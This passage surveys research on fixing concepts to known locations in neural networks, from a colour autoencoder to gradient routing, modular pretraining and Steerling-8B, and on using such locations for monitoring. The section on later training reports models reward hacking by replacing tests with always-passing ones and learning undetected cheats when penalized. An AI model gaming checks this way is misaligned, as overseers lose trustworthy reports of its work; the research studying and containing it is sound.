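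### Anchoring the colour red

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested the first method on a tiny autoencoder for colours. Its encoder turns a colour's red, green and blue values into an activation z of four or five numbers, scaled to length 1. Its decoder then rebuilds the colour from z. To place red along the first axis, v = (1, 0, 0, 0), the researchers minimized

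loss = reconstruction error + λ₁ × average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ + λ₂ × (1 − z · v).

The last term, the anchor, applies only to examples labelled red and is 0 when z points along v. The middle term compares every pair of colours in a batch to keep them from crowding together, but its high power means that only pairs with very similar activations matter. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 contributes less than 0.0001. This term doesn't keep other colours off red's axis.

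About 83 of the 96,064 training samples (0.09%) had a red label. The labels were deliberately noisy, so a colour could be labelled in one batch and not in the next. Other reds ended up nearby, presumably because the encoder tends to give similar colours similar activations.

The researchers then removed red in two ways and compared the damage with predictions. Suppression subtracts the part of z that lies along v, as amnesic probing does. For pure red this leaves almost nothing, so the decoder has only its fixed offsets to work with. If those produce mid-grey, the error should be

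[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] / 3 = 0.25.

The measured error was 0.284, and red came out as dark grey. Lime and purple were unaffected.

Weight ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write to and read from the first axis. The network rescales what is left of z to length 1, so red should turn into a roughly random colour, with an expected error of 1/3. Red's error rose to 0.33, but cyan's also rose, to 0.34, apparently because cyan, the opposite of red, had settled at the other end of the same axis.

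To prevent this, the researchers added two terms that push every colour away from the axis, labelled or not. They start strong, to clear the axis, and weaken later in training so that the anchor can bring red in. Ablation then raised red's error to 0.343 and left cyan intact. A monitor may not need this much isolation, since the sign of the first number would already distinguish red from cyan.

These figures come from the best of 60 networks trained for each experiment. Across all runs, a colour's similarity to red explained an average of 95% of the variation in error after suppression. With the cleared axis, it explained 86% after ablation, and this share varied much more between runs. Fraser and Wielopolski haven't yet tried the method on transformers, where the residual stream might carry a concept around the anchored layer. They also expect that more complex concepts may need a larger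 share of labels.

### Controlling which weights an example changes

In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the example. In its simplest form, an example x changes a group of weights θ by

Δθ = −η m(x) ∂L(x)/∂θ,

where η is the learning rate and L(x) is the loss on x. The mask m(x) is 1 if this example may change the group and 0 if it may not.

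Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024), masking the gradients that flow back through activations. They trained a language model with 303 million parameters on web text. Whenever the next token was "California", gradients could pass only through the first coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. A residual stream coordinate normally has no particular meaning, but the output tokens most closely aligned with this one were forms of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". Adding a single number to the coordinate made the model write about California.

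The researchers routed only one word, but related words ended up in the same region. They call this absorption. Their explanation is that routing the labelled examples builds features in the chosen region that are useful for the wider topic. These features already improve the model's predictions on unlabelled examples of that topic, so less error remains and training does less to build the same features in other weights. This mechanism requires the region to be active on unlabelled text, and absorption didn't appear in a rival method that keeps its modules separate.

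In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking, which masks the gradients of the weights themselves. In each layer, they reserved 64 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens.

| Training text | Reserved weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | Learn | Stay fixed |
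| Labelled as another topic | Switched off | Learn |
| Unlabelled | Learn | Learn |

The researchers tested absorption on a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the other weights. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

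With all masking turned off, Spanish examples still mainly changed the reserved weights, as absorption predicts. But the other weights received only slightly stronger updates from English than from Spanish, so update size can't fully explain the low leakage. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports no strong separation of this kind in exploratory tests. Absorption seems to occur in some settings, but its mechanism is uncertain.

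### What removal and retraining cost

Deleting a reserved region can do a lot of damage to a model's other abilities. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP neurons in each of eight layers. They deleted these neurons, trained the model briefly on ordinary web text to repair the damage, and then retrained it on two virology examples to see how much of its virology knowledge came back.

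| Test text | Loss before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| General web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

Deletion alone hurt general text slightly more than virology. Virology was hurt more only after the repair, when the loss remained 0.18 higher on virology and 0.03 higher on general text. Trying to recover the concept with two examples is also a weak test.

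Shilov and colleagues used a tougher test on a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The model needed 350 steps of further training, or 92 million tokens of biology, to return to ordinary performance on the subject. A model that had never seen articles labelled as biology or related sciences also needed 350 steps. After a standard unlearning method, which alters a finished model, 50 steps were enough. With masking, the model needed 5 to 6% more compute to reach the same performance on general topics.

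In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each sensitive subject its own small module, which a developer can switch on or off. With half the labels missing, an 800-million-parameter model with a subject's module switched off performed as well on that subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained on data filtered to remove the labelled text matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Even with the module off, the model does better than an untrained one because general knowledge of language still helps. With complete labels, switching off modules gave results close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers trained the largest sizes only once.

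Isolating knowledge in a network doesn't have to reduce its general ability. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its model, which isolates knowledge by source, averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard transformer.

### Routing behaviour during later training

Ward and colleagues applied routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. They added two modules to Qwen3-8B and trained it with reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return both a solution and the code that tested it. A simple monitor detected only one kind of cheating, in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes. When the monitor flagged an attempt, only one of the modules could learn from it.

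When the researchers instead penalized flagged attempts, the model learned another way to cheat and used it about 26% of the time. With routing, the model used the detectable method in up to 38% of attempts, but almost never cheated after the researchers deleted the module. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before the reinforcement learning. This experiment can't establish absorption, because the undetectable kinds of cheating never took hold during training. They did in some smaller experiments, and routing still reduced them. Useful skills can also end up in the deleted module, and routing often left models worse at the intended task than penalties did.

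### A direction for every named concept

The most ambitious attempt to fix locations in a language model is Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Its developers labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts and gave each concept its own learned direction. Just before the output, the model rebuilds its activation as

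h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε.

Kᵢ is the direction of named concept i, and kᵢ is the model's estimate of whether the concept is present. The directions Uⱼ have no names, and ε is the remainder. Training can change Kᵢ, unlike v in the colour network, which was fixed in advance, but the developer always knows which parameters hold Kᵢ.

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%.

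A direction that represents a concept just before the output may mean little in earlier layers. When Madsen and colleagues added concepts' directions to earlier activations of the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strong the addition was. They attribute this to the absence of such additions during training. They later trained the model to respond to them, and its scores for expressing the chosen concept improved.

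### Using the known location for monitoring

With a reserved coordinate or module, a developer doesn't have to search for the concept at every checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues suggest detecting when a model is using a particular ability by watching how strongly its reserved module activates. But a developer can't infer how many false alarms this would cause from how much the model loses without the module. A virology module could easily activate for a vaccine researcher as well as for someone planning an attack. The developer would also still need to check the alarm threshold after each update.

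Steerling comes closest to having a built-in monitor, because it estimates whether each named concept is present. Its average cross-entropy error is 0.002, which is hard to interpret because nearly all the concepts are absent from any given passage. If ten out of 33,000 were present, a model that gave every concept the same probability of 10/33,000 would have an error of about 0.003. Detection rates for individual concepts would be much more informative.

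Someone also has to name the concept and label examples of it beforehand, which is the main disadvantage compared with looking for a concept after it appears. A team fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code would have had little reason to reserve a place for a "toxic persona". Absorption can make up for missing labels within a topic, but it probably can't help with a danger that nobody anticipated.

Even a well-chosen location may not hold every copy of the concept. Steerling can also represent information through its unnamed directions or the remainder. After further training, the remainder accounted for about 12% of the total size of the contributions to its predictions. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) found that Steerling's predictions depend almost exclusively on about 500 concepts, so many of the named directions may have little influence. A named concept's activity can also come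 to carry unrelated information if that helps the model predict text. Steerling's developers tried to limit this by sometimes substituting the true labels during training.

A developer can check directly for extra copies of a concept by trying to read it from everything outside its reserved place. Cloud and colleagues did this with an autoencoder for handwritten digits, routing 0 to 4 to one half of the activation and 5 to 9 to the other. They then trained a new decoder on only the second half. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. A developer could similarly train a new probe for harmfulness on all coordinates except the reserved ones.

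Later training might undo this placement. In Dingeto's Pythia experiment, words became harder to read when training continued without the objective that had made them readable. Steerling's measures held steady or improved during another 150 billion tokens of training, but its developers kept the concept objectives for most of that training. A developer may therefore have to keep the constraint through every later stage of training.

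| Source | Largest model | What the researchers localized |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser and Wielopolski | Colour autoencoder | Red |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Biology |
| Cloud and colleagues | 700 million | Virology |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Four specialist subjects |
| Madsen and colleagues | 8 billion | Over 33,000 named concepts |
| Ward and colleagues | 32 billion | Reward hacking |

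The 32-billion-parameter result comes from supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks, with one run per method. The fine-tuned model never cheated when a prompt told it to, while the model without this training cheated about 30% of the time. Routing during pretraining has reached only 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues have yet to work out how to instruction-tune such a model. Anthropic, which collaborated on that work, hasn't used the method in any Claude model. It warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Deception could be one of them, since a model needs to understand it to follow a novel or a game of poker.
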